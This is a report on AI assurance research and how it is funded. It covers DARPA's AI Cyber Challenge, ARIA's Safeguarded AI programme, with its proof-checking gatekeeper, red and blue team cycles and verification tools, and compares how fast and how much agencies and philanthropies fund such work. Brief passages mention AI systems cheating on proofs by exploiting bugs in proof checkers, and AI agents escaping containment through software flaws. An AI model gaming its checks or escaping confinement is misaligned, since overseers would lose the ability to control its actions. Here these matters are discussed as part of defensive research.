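Commercial models improved so quickly in 2026 that the competition's contribution is hard to isolate. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release publicly. In June, Trail of Bits began working with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, which uses models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs and 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week. DARPA's bonus scheme had yielded 83 flaws in about seven months. The difference is large, although the comparison is rough because Patch the Planet had dozens of engineers and its total includes bugs of any severity.

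The finalists had always depended on models built by other companies, which had strong commercial reasons to make them better at programming. AIxCC therefore probably had little to do with the models' growing ability to find flaws, but it may have drawn attention to that potential sooner. Carney says that researchers at Google credited a team's SQLite discovery with inspiring their own work, and that several prominent sceptics changed their minds.

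The finalists argue that their systems are still worth using because they cost less. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching its code with Claude and learn very little. His company has an interest in the comparison, and using the open-source systems also means paying for commercial models. A fair test would run a finalist's system and an ordinary coding agent on the same 2026 model with the same budget, then compare how many patches maintainers accepted from each. It would need new flaws, because the competition's published ones may be in current models' training data.

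DARPA's decision to make a patch worth three times as much as a proof may have more lasting value, because finding bugs is no longer the hardest part. Trail of Bits later counted 2,036 potential bugs reported through Patch the Planet. Of these, 1,357 had been confirmed, but maintainers had merged only 466 fixes.

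## What is ARIA's Safeguarded AI building, and why did its plan change?

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims for mathematical proof that software is correct. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, a patch could pass every automatic test and still be wrong. The programme's first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple (usually known as davidad), wanted to use such proofs to control powerful AI where mistakes could be dangerous, such as in an electricity grid. Since May 2026 the programme has concentrated on using AI to produce proofs about other software. Much of the mathematics is the same, but ARIA no longer expects the programme to settle how the world deploys powerful AI.

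### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple and several colleagues described the general approach in a paper of May 2024 and named it guaranteed safe AI. Developers normally test a model and hope that it will behave as well in use. Under guaranteed safe AI, a system must supply a proof that its proposed action is acceptable before anyone carries the action out. ARIA's original thesis, which came out a few months before the paper, applied the idea in four steps:

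1. People, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the part of the world that the system will affect.
2. They write a safety specification, which defines the harmful outcomes and the highest probability of them that people will accept.
3. An AI system proposes an action, or a controller that will take many actions, along with a proof that it meets the specification if the model is right.
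4. A small program called the gatekeeper checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the action goes ahead. If not, a simpler backup system stays in charge.

Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is quick, just as a sudoku is much quicker to check than to solve. The AI searching for proofs can therefore be as large and opaque as its makers like. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in a 2026 call for proposals that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". People still have to trust the model of the world, the specification and the gatekeeper.

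### A grid controller with a limited risk of failure

Suppose an AI system plans a day's electricity supply for a town (the numbers are invented). Demand may exceed the forecast, so the plan must include spare generating capacity. According to the world model, the chance that demand exceeds the forecast by more than 30 megawatts in any hour is at most 1 in 1,000. For 50 megawatts, it is at most 1 in 100,000. The specification limits the chance of a blackout during the day to 1 in 1,000.

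The chance of a blackout in at least one of the 24 hours cannot be greater than the sum of the hourly chances:

*P*(blackout during the day) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₂₄

The AI first proposes a reserve of 30 megawatts because it is cheap. The sum is 24 × 1/1,000 = 2.4%, which is above the limit of 0.1%, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan. With 50 megawatts the sum is 24 × 1/100,000 = 0.024%, and the plan goes ahead. The gatekeeper only has to look up 24 numbers and add them. It needs no information about how the AI chose the plan, and the sum is valid even if one bad hour makes another more likely.

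A real controller responds to events as they happen, so it needs a more flexible kind of proof. One option is a function *V* that gives every possible state of the grid a number. *V* is never negative, and it is at least 1 in any state that counts as a blackout. From every other state, the average value of *V* a moment later is no higher than its value now. It follows that

*P*(blackout at any time) ≤ *V*(starting state)

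If *V* starts at 0.0005, the chance of a blackout is at most 1 in 2,000. A higher chance would push the average of *V* above its starting value, which the last condition rules out. Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale. Writing one by hand may be impossible for a large grid, but engineers can train a neural network to act as *V* and then check that it meets the conditions. Ammann relies on such "neural certificates" for systems too complex for ordinary proof.

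A grid can also fail for reasons unrelated to AI, so Ammann suggests that a specification could limit the probability of harm relative to what it would have been if the AI had done nothing.

### The original technical areas

Dalrymple divided the programme into Scaffolding, Machine Learning and Applications. Scaffolding covered the languages and software that people and machines would need to write world models and specifications and to check proofs. Ammann later inherited 22 teams of theorists from this area, whose joint task was to write a dissertation-length definition of the languages. ARIA set aside £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the software and its user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025).

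The machine-learning area would have produced AI that was good at writing the models and proofs. ARIA (2025) planned to give a single organisation £18 million to run all of this research, after paying up to five teams a total of £1 million to prepare proposals. The organisation had to be a non-profit because it might end up with powerful technology. In an earlier invitation, ARIA asked for world-class cybersecurity and a diverse board whose main duty was to ensure that decisions about releasing the technology served humanity.

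Nine teams in the applications area prepared to use the gatekeeper in real industries (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025). Possible settings included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. HASH, a start-up whose work is featured on the programme's website, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

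The plan was vulnerable because the applications teams could not show a working gatekeeper without an AI that could produce proofs for it, and a single new organisation was responsible for that AI.

### Two assumptions that failed

The original thesis depended on general-purpose AI improving slowly enough for a specialised research team to be worth its cost. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had also exceeded expectations. He now expected general models to soon acquire many of the skills ARIA had meant to pay for, and thought he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA had stopped the competition close to its 1 October 2025 application deadline, and it moved the £18 million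 to the proof tools.

This was probably the right decision. ARIA had planned for the research to run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, and a new organisation with £18 million would have struggled to keep ahead of commercial models for two years. But the public also lost out, because the non-profit's board would have had a duty to it. Although the gatekeeper means that nobody has to trust the commercial models, ARIA's teams now depend on them, and their owners can change the price or withdraw access.

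The other assumption was political. Dalrymple hoped that a convincing demonstration would create agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. By 2026 companies were offering very capable models to the public through chat services. When ARIA cancelled the second phase of the applications work early that year, it said events had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". In her 2026 thesis, Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely to come in time. She cites measurements by METR and the research organisation Epoch AI for the pace of AI progress, but no comparable evidence about international agreement, so her claim about agreement is a judgement.

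The lack of agreement damaged the original plan more than the speed of AI progress did. Fast progress made one part of the work unnecessary, but without an agreement, anyone whose request the gatekeeper blocked could take it to an unguarded model. A working gatekeeper would still have been useful to a grid operator, but it would have done little to protect the public from dangerous AI.

The cancelled phase would have funded more cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. ARIA let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few of them. It also renumbered the technical areas in May 2026, so "TA2" means machine learning in older documents and applications in newer ones.

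| Original area | Original purpose | What ARIA did with it |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Languages and software for models, specifications and proofs | Renamed it Tooling and gave it more money and a wider scope |
| TA2, Machine Learning | AI that can write models and proofs | Cancelled it |
| TA3, Applications | The gatekeeper at work in industries such as energy | Cancelled the second phase, renumbered the area TA2 and made cybersecurity its initial focus |

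### Who directs the programme

Dalrymple handed over to Ammann in spring 2026 after almost three years in charge, according to ARIA (2026), and became a technical adviser. Ammann had helped to run the programme as its technical specialist since before it began, so the change of director was less of a break than the change of plan. In mid-October 2026 ARIA's website named Ammann as Programme Director. By 2 December the same page no longer listed her or any other director, though it still listed Dalrymple and three other team members. ARIA gave no explanation on the page, so it is unclear whether Ammann still holds the post.

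### Proof tools for machines

Ammann's revised thesis starts from the premise that AI agents now write software faster than people can check it. She expects the same problem to spread to engineering and science. The tooling area is meant to let large numbers of agents produce proofs along with their work.

The theorists are looking for a common mathematical language. A model of a modern grid might combine power lines, wind forecasts, control software and a neural network, and specialists describe each of these in a different notation. Most of the teams draw on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. If they succeed, engineers could join separate models and reuse the proofs about each part to prove something about the whole. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of data that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which led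 to the database language SQL. By late September 2026 at least seven of the 22 theory projects had closed, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

A second group is building the software that will store and check the proofs. Existing proof software suits people who write text files and wait for an answer. Ammann wants something closer to a database that accepts a new statement only with a valid proof. Each agent would work on its own copy and merge its results later, and the system would record dead ends. If two agents made incompatible changes, the software would identify the rule they had broken, whereas today's tools often show only which lines of text differ.

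Other teams work on the decisions that people will still have to make, such as how much risk is acceptable and whose view should count. They also study how one organisation can rely on another's proof. For instance, a regulator would need to know that a proof applies to the product on sale and not an earlier version. The manufacturer might want to show this without revealing its code.

Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train models on the toolkit, which ARIA intends to release as open source. Cheating on a proof is much harder than cheating on tests, but it may still be possible because proof checkers are software and contain mistakes. Ammann expects AI to find those mistakes through sheer persistence, so she invited teams to verify the checkers as well.

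Such plans need a good measure of what AI can already prove. ARIA is funding Galois, a formal methods company, to build a benchmark called Metron. It will test how well models reason about code at several levels of detail, to separate faults in the models from problems that better tools could fix.

### Eight projects and a permanent opponent

ARIA chose cybersecurity as the first application because AI is making attacks cheaper and because software gives quick feedback. Ammann's call for proposals cites Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Defenders who patch flaws one at a time have to find each one before attackers do, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including undiscovered ones.

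The call offered £20 million for three to six "Blue Teams", which build and verify software, and one independent "Red Team", which attacks it. Ammann's programme eventually committed £22 million to eight projects, an average of £2.75 million each. Their targets range from software that confines AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. In November 2026 the programme was still inviting more Blue Teams to apply.

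One example in the call concerns WireGuard, software that creates encrypted connections between computers. Many organisations use it to build private networks, in which a control program decides which devices may connect to which. An attacker might try to register a false device, or use a stolen laptop after the company has withdrawn its access. The specification requires that only authorised devices can find and reach each part of the network. A team would have to prove that this remains true as devices join, change their encryption keys and leave, in any order.

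Each cycle lasts eight weeks. A Blue Team spends six weeks building a component and proving its properties, while a Red Team can watch. The Red Team then has one week to break the result and report how it did so. In the last week, the Blue Team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA. The new target may be more ambitious if AI has improved in the meantime. The programme has time for at most about eight cycles.

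This arrangement avoids some of the weaknesses of DARPA's GARD. The attackers know exactly how the defence works and can invent attacks, whereas GARD's teams had to rely on published ones. ARIA also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can look for gaps the Red Team missed. A week is very short, though, especially since ARIA expected the Red Team to deal with three to five systems at once and the portfolio is now larger. A component that survives has passed a useful check of its assumptions, but a determined enemy would have much longer.

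### Evidence that the bet could pay off

The strongest evidence that proof can protect real machines comes from High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), the DARPA programme that Kathleen Fisher created before she led ARIA. HACMS used formally verified software in working vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. According to Ammann, components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained red-team attacks. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. If it works correctly, an intruder who takes over one program cannot use that program to take over the others, so engineers don't have to verify all the vehicle's software.

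CSIAC, an information centre that serves the US Department of Defense, also sees HACMS as showing that formal methods can secure military systems. Neither judgement is fully independent, since DARPA belongs to the same department and Fisher now runs ARIA. Even so, the result is more convincing than a laboratory test because the attackers targeted real vehicles.

The obstacle was that verification took too much labour to make sense for more than a few vital components. The seL4 microkernel has about 9,300 lines of code, and verifying it took roughly 27 person-years, or about 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor), took six person-years and needed about 100,000 lines of proof.

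ARIA's case that AI can reduce the labour relies heavily on a benchmark that Bursuc and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 12,504 formal specifications, and for each one an AI model must write a program and a machine-checked proof that the program is correct. The models tested were off-the-shelf.

| Language | Share of tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

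The differences arise partly because Dafny finds many steps of a proof automatically, while a Lean user generally has to supply more of them. Verus adds proofs to Rust, which programmers already use for security-critical software, so its 44% may be the most relevant figure for ARIA. The models are at least a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

A high score on separate tasks does not mean that AI can verify a large system. If a system had 20 parts and a model succeeded with each part 82% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all 20 at the first attempt only about 2% of the time. The checker identifies each failure and the model can try again, so failures use computing time but don't make the result less secure. A harder problem is that the parts of a real system depend on one another, and proof effort has historically grown faster than system size. The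 benchmark also supplies the specification, which somebody has to write for a real system.

ARIA presents all this as an experiment. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter arguing for the call, asks whether AI-assisted proof could support an effort on the scale of the preparations for the Y2K bug. The eight projects should be a better test of this than the benchmark, because their results have to work as products.

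### Objections to guaranteed safe AI

A proof applies only to the model of the world, which may not match the real world. In the grid example, suppose a storm raises the hourly chance of a shortfall above 50 megawatts to 1 in 1,000. The risk of a blackout during the day could then be as high as 2.4%, but the gatekeeper would still accept the proof because it is valid for the old model.

Ammann's programme has two ways to address this. The first is to let the model use a range where nobody knows a probability. The plan with 50 megawatts can tolerate a moderate error, since it would meet the specification even if the hourly chance were 1 in 24,000, about four times the estimate. Protection against the storm would require a much wider range and a larger, more expensive reserve. The programme also aims to develop software that compares events with the model and warns people when they diverge.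 A certified controller could then hand over to a backup. That would help, but DARPA's SAIL-ON agents often failed to detect a change or detected it late.

These replies are reasonable for a grid, which engineers have measured for decades, but much weaker for a general AI system that advises millions of people, because nobody can reliably model how its advice will affect them. This is the most serious objection to the original aim of putting all powerful AI behind a gatekeeper.

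A specification can also be wrong. If the grid's specification defines a blackout as a loss of power to the entire town, a plan could satisfy it while cutting off one district every evening. An AI that searches hard for cheap plans may well find this one. Supporters can reply that people can at least read a written specification, unlike whatever aims a neural network has acquired in training. The programme's interface teams are working on ways to reveal hidden assumptions and unusual cases, but the protection still depends on somebody noticing that a rule is missing. The programme is also looking for fair ways to set acceptable levels of risk.

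It is also possible that no one can find a proof. The gatekeeper must refuse any action that lacks one, so the system could be safe but useless. Ammann accepts that an exact proof may be unattainable for a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. Neural certificates are a promising alternative, but there is still little evidence that they will work on such large systems.

The narrower plan greatly reduces the problem of incomplete world models, because engineers designed the software and the processor and can describe both far better than the weather. Ammann also limits her claim to attacks that consist of sending data over a network or a similar connection. She leaves out phishing, faulty configuration, tampering by suppliers and physical measurements that leak secrets. By the estimate in her call, the attacks she does cover cause 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, so the proofs would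 not cover most of the damage. Some gaps remain even within these limits. For example, manufacturers often describe a processor's behaviour only in hundreds of pages of prose, and readers can interpret an ambiguous passage differently.

Wrong specifications are nearly as much of a problem as before. In the WireGuard example, the proof depends on the assumption that the organisation has identified its users correctly, so a criminal who tricks the organisation into issuing genuine credentials counts as an authorised user. The Red Team can look for such assumptions, which is the best reason for attacking software that a team has already proved correct.

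ARIA will be able to measure whether proofs are too hard to find, since every eight weeks the teams will learn how large a component they can verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* concludes that more advanced AI could remove many of the practical barriers to verification, though not all of them. Adoption may remain a barrier. ARIA cannot make a water company install the software, though it can reassign the commercial rights or require the team to release the software openly if the team takes no steps towards using or selling it within 12 months of finishing.

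Dalrymple's original question, how to make powerful AI itself safe to use, is now a smaller part of the programme. A verified container, for instance, could prevent an AI agent from escaping through a software flaw, but it would not stop the agent from misusing access that its users had given it.

### Scaling Trust

ARIA has a separate programme, Scaling Trust, for agents that deal with one another on behalf of different people, negotiating, making payments and coordinating work. These people may have no reason to trust each other's software. *UK's ARIA Opens £50M Fund for Trustworthy AI Agent Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports that the programme has nearly £50 million. Teams could apply for £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting three to 18 months.

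Suppose a hospital's agent orders medicine from a supplier's agent. Safeguarded AI's tools might prove that the hospital's software never exceeds its budget, but the hospital also needs to know that the other agent really represents the supplier and will keep to the agreement. ARIA now groups the two programmes under the heading "Trust Everything, Everywhere". They overlap most where one organisation must check another's claims without seeing its private data.

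## How quickly does the money reach researchers?

ARIA planned to take 104 days from publishing its 2026 cybersecurity call to the first day of work. DARPA planned to take 292 days for its GARD program. Neither figure shows when researchers receive the money, and ARIA normally reimburses teams only after they have spent their own. Philanthropic funders can move faster than either agency, but some quote longer decision times than ARIA does.

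### What kind of agreement the researcher signs

Applicants selected for GARD could receive a procurement contract, a grant, a cooperative agreement or an other transaction (OT). DARPA said the choice would depend on the nature of the work and how closely DARPA and the recipient had to interact.

A procurement contract is a purchase, so federal acquisition rules govern the price, the accounts and many of the other terms, and an official must determine that the price is reasonable. This can take a long time with a company that has never sold to the government and does not keep its accounts in the required form. A grant supports work that serves a public purpose, with little involvement from the agency, while under a cooperative agreement the agency's staff take a substantial part in the work. Universities handle both routinely, and the standard terms leave little to negotiate.

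An other transaction (OT) agreement is exempt from most federal procurement rules. Congress first gave DARPA the authority to use OTs in 1989, partly to attract companies that would refuse an ordinary contract. The two sides can write their own terms on payment, accounting and intellectual property, but writing an agreement from scratch may take longer than signing a standard one. An OT can save time after the research ends. If the original award was competitive and the prototype succeeds, the government can order production without another competition.

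A prize requires no negotiation over costs, but teams are paid only after they have done the work. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams on the open track could not win any money until the semifinal, a year after the launch. DARPA made advance payments to small businesses to get around this problem.

DARPA's quickest route for AI research is AI Exploration, which it created in 2018. The agency publishes a short description of one narrow topic and aims to have teams at work within 90 days. Each award is worth at most $1 million and lasts up to 18 months. There is much less to negotiate because the topic is narrow, the price is capped, and DARPA supplies a model agreement in advance. This probably explains the speed better than the fact that the awards are other transactions (OTs).

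### Are other transactions really faster?

The evidence that other transactions (OTs) speed up funding is weaker than the enthusiasm for them suggests. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology mainly through OTs, aims to make awards in 60 to 90 days but has often taken longer, by its own figures. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticised the Pentagon's data on OTs.

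Even good data could make OTs look faster than they are, because officials tend to choose them for small prototypes and willing commercial partners, and those awards might have moved quickly under any agreement. A fair test would compare OTs with other awards of similar size, for similar work, made by the same office in the same year. Until someone does this, it is safer to say that an OT removes some causes of delay than that it makes an award faster.

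American policy has nevertheless moved towards OTs. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and OTs where it could. Another order that month told officials to keep only the federal acquisition rules that are required by law or needed for sound purchasing, and the Pentagon began using much of the rewritten text in early 2026. The rewrite should help performers with procurement contracts, but OTs were already exempt from most of these rules.

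By contrast, an order of August 2025 added a step before grants are awarded, requiring senior political appointees to review new funding announcements and discretionary grants. The two changes may therefore favour companies over universities, which did most of the work in GARD. It is too early to tell how much either has affected the average wait.

### What the law lets ARIA skip

Parliament exempted ARIA from the rules that govern how British public bodies buy goods and services. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) confirm that the usual obligations on a "contracting authority" do not apply to it. A one-line change to the *Public Contracts Regulations* brought the exemption into effect on 25 January 2023, the month the agency opened. Parliament has since replaced those regulations with a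 law that also excludes ARIA, in the same list as MI5, MI6 and GCHQ.

This freedom matters most when ARIA buys a service. The Red Team in the cybersecurity call works under a service contract worth £2–3 million. An ordinary public body would have to publish formal notices for this, follow a prescribed procedure and pause before signing so that losing bidders could object. The exemption makes much less difference to the Blue Teams, because they receive research funding and a public body that makes a grant is not buying anything. ARIA must also comply with the Subsidy Control Act, which limits public aid to businesses, so it uses different agreements for universities, for companies doing basic research and for companies with more mature technology.

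ARIA does not use all of its freedom. It can make an award directly, without a competition, but treats open competition as its default.

The 2022 Act also allows ARIA to lend money, award prizes, buy shares in companies and form joint ventures. Ministers may attach conditions to its funding and give it directions on national security, but they cannot dissolve it by regulation until February 2032, ten years after the Act passed. ARIA is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which spares its staff some paperwork but means that researchers cannot use a request under that Act to find out how long past awards took.

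Fixed terms probably speed up funding more than any of these powers do. ARIA told applicants to Ammann's call that it "will not negotiate the terms of the funding". Winners would discuss only their activities, milestones and budget, and ARIA expected them to sign within four weeks of learning they had won. The drawback is that a university whose lawyers object to a clause has to accept it or give up the money.

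The application process is also light. ARIA limited applications to five pages for Blue Teams and three for Red Teams. Under its general rules, it asks only shortlisted applicants for a full cost breakdown and sends no feedback to those it rejects. It may use generative AI as an additional reviewer, but a staff member reads the output and people make the decision. ARIA also pays all eligible costs, so applicants do not have to find a second funder.

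ARIA's smallest awards are its opportunity seeds, which range from £10,000 to £500,000 and last up to three years. They support work outside the scope of a formal programme, so researchers do not have to wait for a programme to open a suitable call. ARIA encourages applicants to ask for more money if it would let them finish sooner. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* lists eleven projects on proving the origin or identity of physical things, including one that puts encrypted markings inside manufactured parts. The agency does not say how long these awards took to make, so it is unclear whether smaller sums arrive sooner.

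### From the call to the first day of work

The table puts the calls on the same scale. The clock starts when the agency publishes the call and stops when research begins.

| Call | Published | Proposals due | Decisions | Work begins | Total time | Plan or record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI (DARPA) | August 2016 | – | – | May 2017 | About 9 months | Record |
| GARD (DARPA) | 12 February 2019 | 11 April 2019 | – | 1 December 2019 | 292 days | Plan |
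| TrojAI (IARPA) | May 2019 | – | – | 2020 | At least 7 months | Record |
| AI Exploration (DARPA) | Varies by topic | – | – | – | 90 days | Plan |
| Safeguarded AI cybersecurity, first round (ARIA) | 20 May 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 31 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 104 days | Plan |

DARPA's timetable for GARD was almost three times as long as ARIA's, and nearly all of the difference came after the proposal deadline. DARPA gave applicants 58 days to write their proposals, and ARIA gave them 42. DARPA then allowed 234 days to choose the teams, agree terms and begin, whereas ARIA allowed 62.

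Some of that saving reflects a smaller task. GARD's teams all needed a common testbed, whereas ARIA's Blue Teams could work on separate components. GARD's start date was also only an assumption that DARPA gave applicants for budgeting, though it was realistic, since DARPA's XAI had taken about nine months.

The date when GARD's performers started work is harder to establish. In April 2020, about 14 months after the call, Intel announced that it would lead a team with the Georgia Institute of Technology. But companies often publicise an award well after they sign it, and Intel described first-phase research as already in progress. Kitware announced its contract to lead the evaluation for AIQ, DARPA's programme on guarantees for AI, 16 months after proposals were due, but it may also have started work before the announcement.

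Public workshops can give well-connected researchers a head start that the table does not show. DARPA held a proposers' day for GARD, where potential applicants could meet the programme manager and look for partners, six days before it published the call. IARPA held one for TrojAI in February 2019, about three months before its call, so researchers who attended had much longer to form a team than those who first heard of the programme in May.

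ARIA's 104 days are a promise that has not yet been confirmed. Ammann's programme has since funded eight projects, but it said only that it would name the successful teams "in the coming months" and gave no dates for the agreements. A late public announcement would not prove that the awards were late, just as Intel's announcement does not prove that DARPA's awards were late. Checking the promise would require the dates on which each team signed and started work.

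ARIA now reviews new applications every quarter, although Ammann had expected to review them about once a month after the first round. The second round opened on 4 September 2026, with a deadline of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. Anyone who applied on the last day would wait 30 days for an answer, the same as in the first round. Someone who missed the deadline by a day might wait about four months, instead of the roughly two months expected under monthly reviews.

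That delay reduces a team's research time, because the programme's research ends in November 2027 no matter when the team joins. A team that heard at the end of February and took four weeks to sign would have only about eight months left, while ARIA had originally wanted projects of 10 to 15 months. The fixed end date does give everyone a reason to hurry.

### The wait for the first payment

ARIA pays its grants in arrears, so a team with a signed agreement must still pay its costs before it can claim them back. ARIA normally pays every quarter, but a team can ask to be paid monthly. Every invoice needs evidence for each item above £100.

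If a Blue Team starts on 1 September 2026, as planned, and claims quarterly, it could send its first invoice at the start of December, 195 days after ARIA published the call and five months after the application deadline. If it claims monthly, it could send the first invoice at the start of October, 134 days after publication. ARIA would then have to check the invoice and pay it.

The sums could be large for a new company. ARIA expected a Blue Team to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average eight-week cycle. At that rate, it would spend about £325,000 on computing in its first three months, on top of pay for its two to four staff. A university can usually cover these costs for three months, but a start-up may have to borrow or raise money from investors. The Red Team could invoice sooner, after about eight weeks, because its payments depend on completing work in each cycle.

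American awards vary more. Research contracts often repay costs monthly, and an OT may pay fixed amounts at agreed milestones. Foundations usually pay a grant, or its first instalment, in advance. A team could therefore wait three months longer for money from an ARIA award than from a foundation grant that started on the same day. For a small group without savings, this could matter more than whether a funder takes a few weeks longer to decide.

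### What philanthropic funders promise

Philanthropic funders move at different speeds. The Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, accepts proposals all year and reviews them after four quarterly deadlines. According to its *Request for Proposals* for work on AI security, it aims to decide within eight weeks of each deadline. Staff read the proposals first and send strong ones to technical advisers. Applicants may also get follow-up questions or a short call.

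That is up to 56 days from deadline to decision, compared with ARIA's planned 30. The full wait depends on when the researcher applies. A proposal sent on 1 April would wait 90 days for the June deadline and might not get an answer until 25 August, 146 days after it was sent. One sent on 30 June could get its answer also on 25 August, after 56 days. ARIA's quarterly rounds have the same weakness. Both sets of figures are targets.

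The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises a few wealthy donors, also works in rounds. Several people assess the applicants independently, and software combines their judgements into a proposed division of the money. A round usually takes several months, because nobody can receive a recommendation until the whole group has finished. The fund offers separate "speculation grants" to organisations that cannot wait that long.

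The Long-Term Future Fund mainly supports individuals and small projects, and it considers applications as they arrive. Its speed depends on a few fund managers, many of them part-time, and people who have run it have acknowledged long delays.

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, employs specialist staff who can investigate a promising group without a public competition. It also holds competitions, including a 2025 call for technical AI safety research. The call stayed open for 68 days, longer than ARIA's, but applicants began with an expression of interest of no more than 300 words, so they could learn that an idea did not fit before writing a full proposal.

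Regranting is probably the quickest of these methods. A donor gives a knowledgeable person a budget, and that person can offer some of it to a researcher after a conversation. No panel has to meet, so a decision may take only days. The organisation that holds the money, such as the American non-profit Manifund, still has to make its own checks before paying. The method works best when the regranter already knows the researcher, so it is of little use to people without the right contacts.

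A fair comparison of these funders would need the dates of each application, decision and first payment, including for applicants who were rejected. Averages based only on successful grants could leave out many applicants who are still waiting for an answer. It would also be wrong to compare a £20,000 grant to one person with a £3 million contract for a software team. ARIA's seeds and DARPA's AI Exploration awards are closer matches for many philanthropic grants.

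### Starting something new

An ARPA-style agency is much slower when it has no programme in the right field, because it has to recruit a manager and approve a programme before it can open a call. ARIA planned to open applications for its third group of Programme Directors in August 2026, and the new directors would start developing their programmes nine months later, in May 2027. Dalrymple had been at ARIA for roughly a year when research under Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024.

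A foundation with suitable staff can fund a new subject as soon as it receives a good proposal. Without them, it first has to recruit staff or pay for outside advice. The speed advantage is therefore greatest for funders that already specialise in AI safety, and it would shrink if the subject were as new to them as to the agency. ARIA's seeds reduce the gap in fields where it already has a director, because the director can fund an early idea before committing to a whole programme.

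### Changing work that has already started

A manager can redirect a running programme faster than an agency could start another. In GARD, DARPA planned monthly calls with each funded team and a formal review about every six months. It also reserved the right to divide an award into options with agreed prices and to decide at the end of a phase whether to pay for more work. A manager could therefore suggest a new approach within weeks, but might have to wait more than a year, until the end of a phase, to move a large sum.

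ARIA has shortened this cycle. Innovate UK Business Connect reported that ARIA's 2025 call for teams to build proof software scheduled a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. The cybersecurity teams agree a new target every eight weeks. Across the agency, ARIA reviews projects quarterly and rates each one green, amber or red. After a review, a director may change a project's funding or required results.

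Moving money from one group of teams to another is slower. ARIA stopped its machine-learning competition around the beginning of October 2025. It opened the cybersecurity call more than seven months later, on 20 May 2026, and planned for the teams to start in September. That left about 11 months between the cancellation and the planned start of the new work, although the cybersecurity teams were only one part of the revised programme. Ammann's programme assured the existing tooling teams that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change.

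A foundation can also redirect money that it has promised but not paid. However, it often pays in advance and for an organisation's general running costs, so it may have little left to withhold and no agreed research to revise. The recipient can change direction at once, without asking anyone or waiting for a review, but a funder that wants a change may have to wait until the recipient applies for its next grant.

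## How much do the agencies spend compared with philanthropy?

By a rough count of recent figures, DARPA and ARIA spend about 60 cents on AI assurance for every dollar that the main philanthropic funders give to AI safety. If only work on misalignment and loss of control counts, the agencies spend less than 20 cents. The 60-cent figure could well be higher, because the known contracts cover only part of DARPA's current work.

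### Promised, awarded and spent

A funder promises money, then awards it to particular teams, who spend it over the following years. Confusing these stages can easily double or halve a total. ARIA has promised £59 million for Safeguarded AI, Ammann's programme, which has awarded £22 million of it to eight cybersecurity projects. When Ammann published her revised thesis in May 2026, the tooling area was fully funded, but some of the applications money had no recipient yet. The teams have spent less than ARIA has awarded because ARIA pays them in arrears.

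In the US, Congress can change the budget an agency requests. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows that DARPA requested $432.3 million for its main basic-research budget in the 2018 financial year (October 2017 to September 2018) and ended up with $403.4 million, or 6.7% less. Congress made general cuts of $14.5 million, $11.8 million was transferred to small-business research schemes, and DARPA moved the remaining $2.6 million elsewhere. A request for a single programme may differ from its final budget by a similar proportion or more.

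### What the agencies pay for

The best programme-level figures come from another part of the same budget. DARPA (2019) lists $17.4 million for XAI in 2018, $18.8 million in 2019 and a request for $26.1 million in 2020. It lists almost as much for Assured Autonomy, a programme on machines that continue to learn, such as self-driving vehicles. Existing verification methods worked only for systems that did not learn and whose surroundings engineers understood well. Assured Autonomy's teams combined formal verification with simulation and "assurance cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

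For GARD, DefenseScoop (2024) gives only the Pentagon's last budget request. DARPA's *AIxCC* gives the prize money for the AI Cyber Challenge but not the cost of running the competition, and some of the prize money came from the health agency ARPA-H. The figures for DARPA's two newest programmes, AIQ and SABER, come from contracts that companies and trade publications have announced.

The yearly rate in the table is the amount divided by the number of years it covers. For example, Safeguarded AI runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, so its rate is £59 million / 3.5 = £16.9 million a year. The rates for Scaling Trust and the AIQ contract are based on an assumed period of three years.

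| Programme | Source | Period | What the amount covers | Amount | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | DARPA | 2018–2020 | Programme budget, with 2020 as requested | $62.3m | $20.8m |
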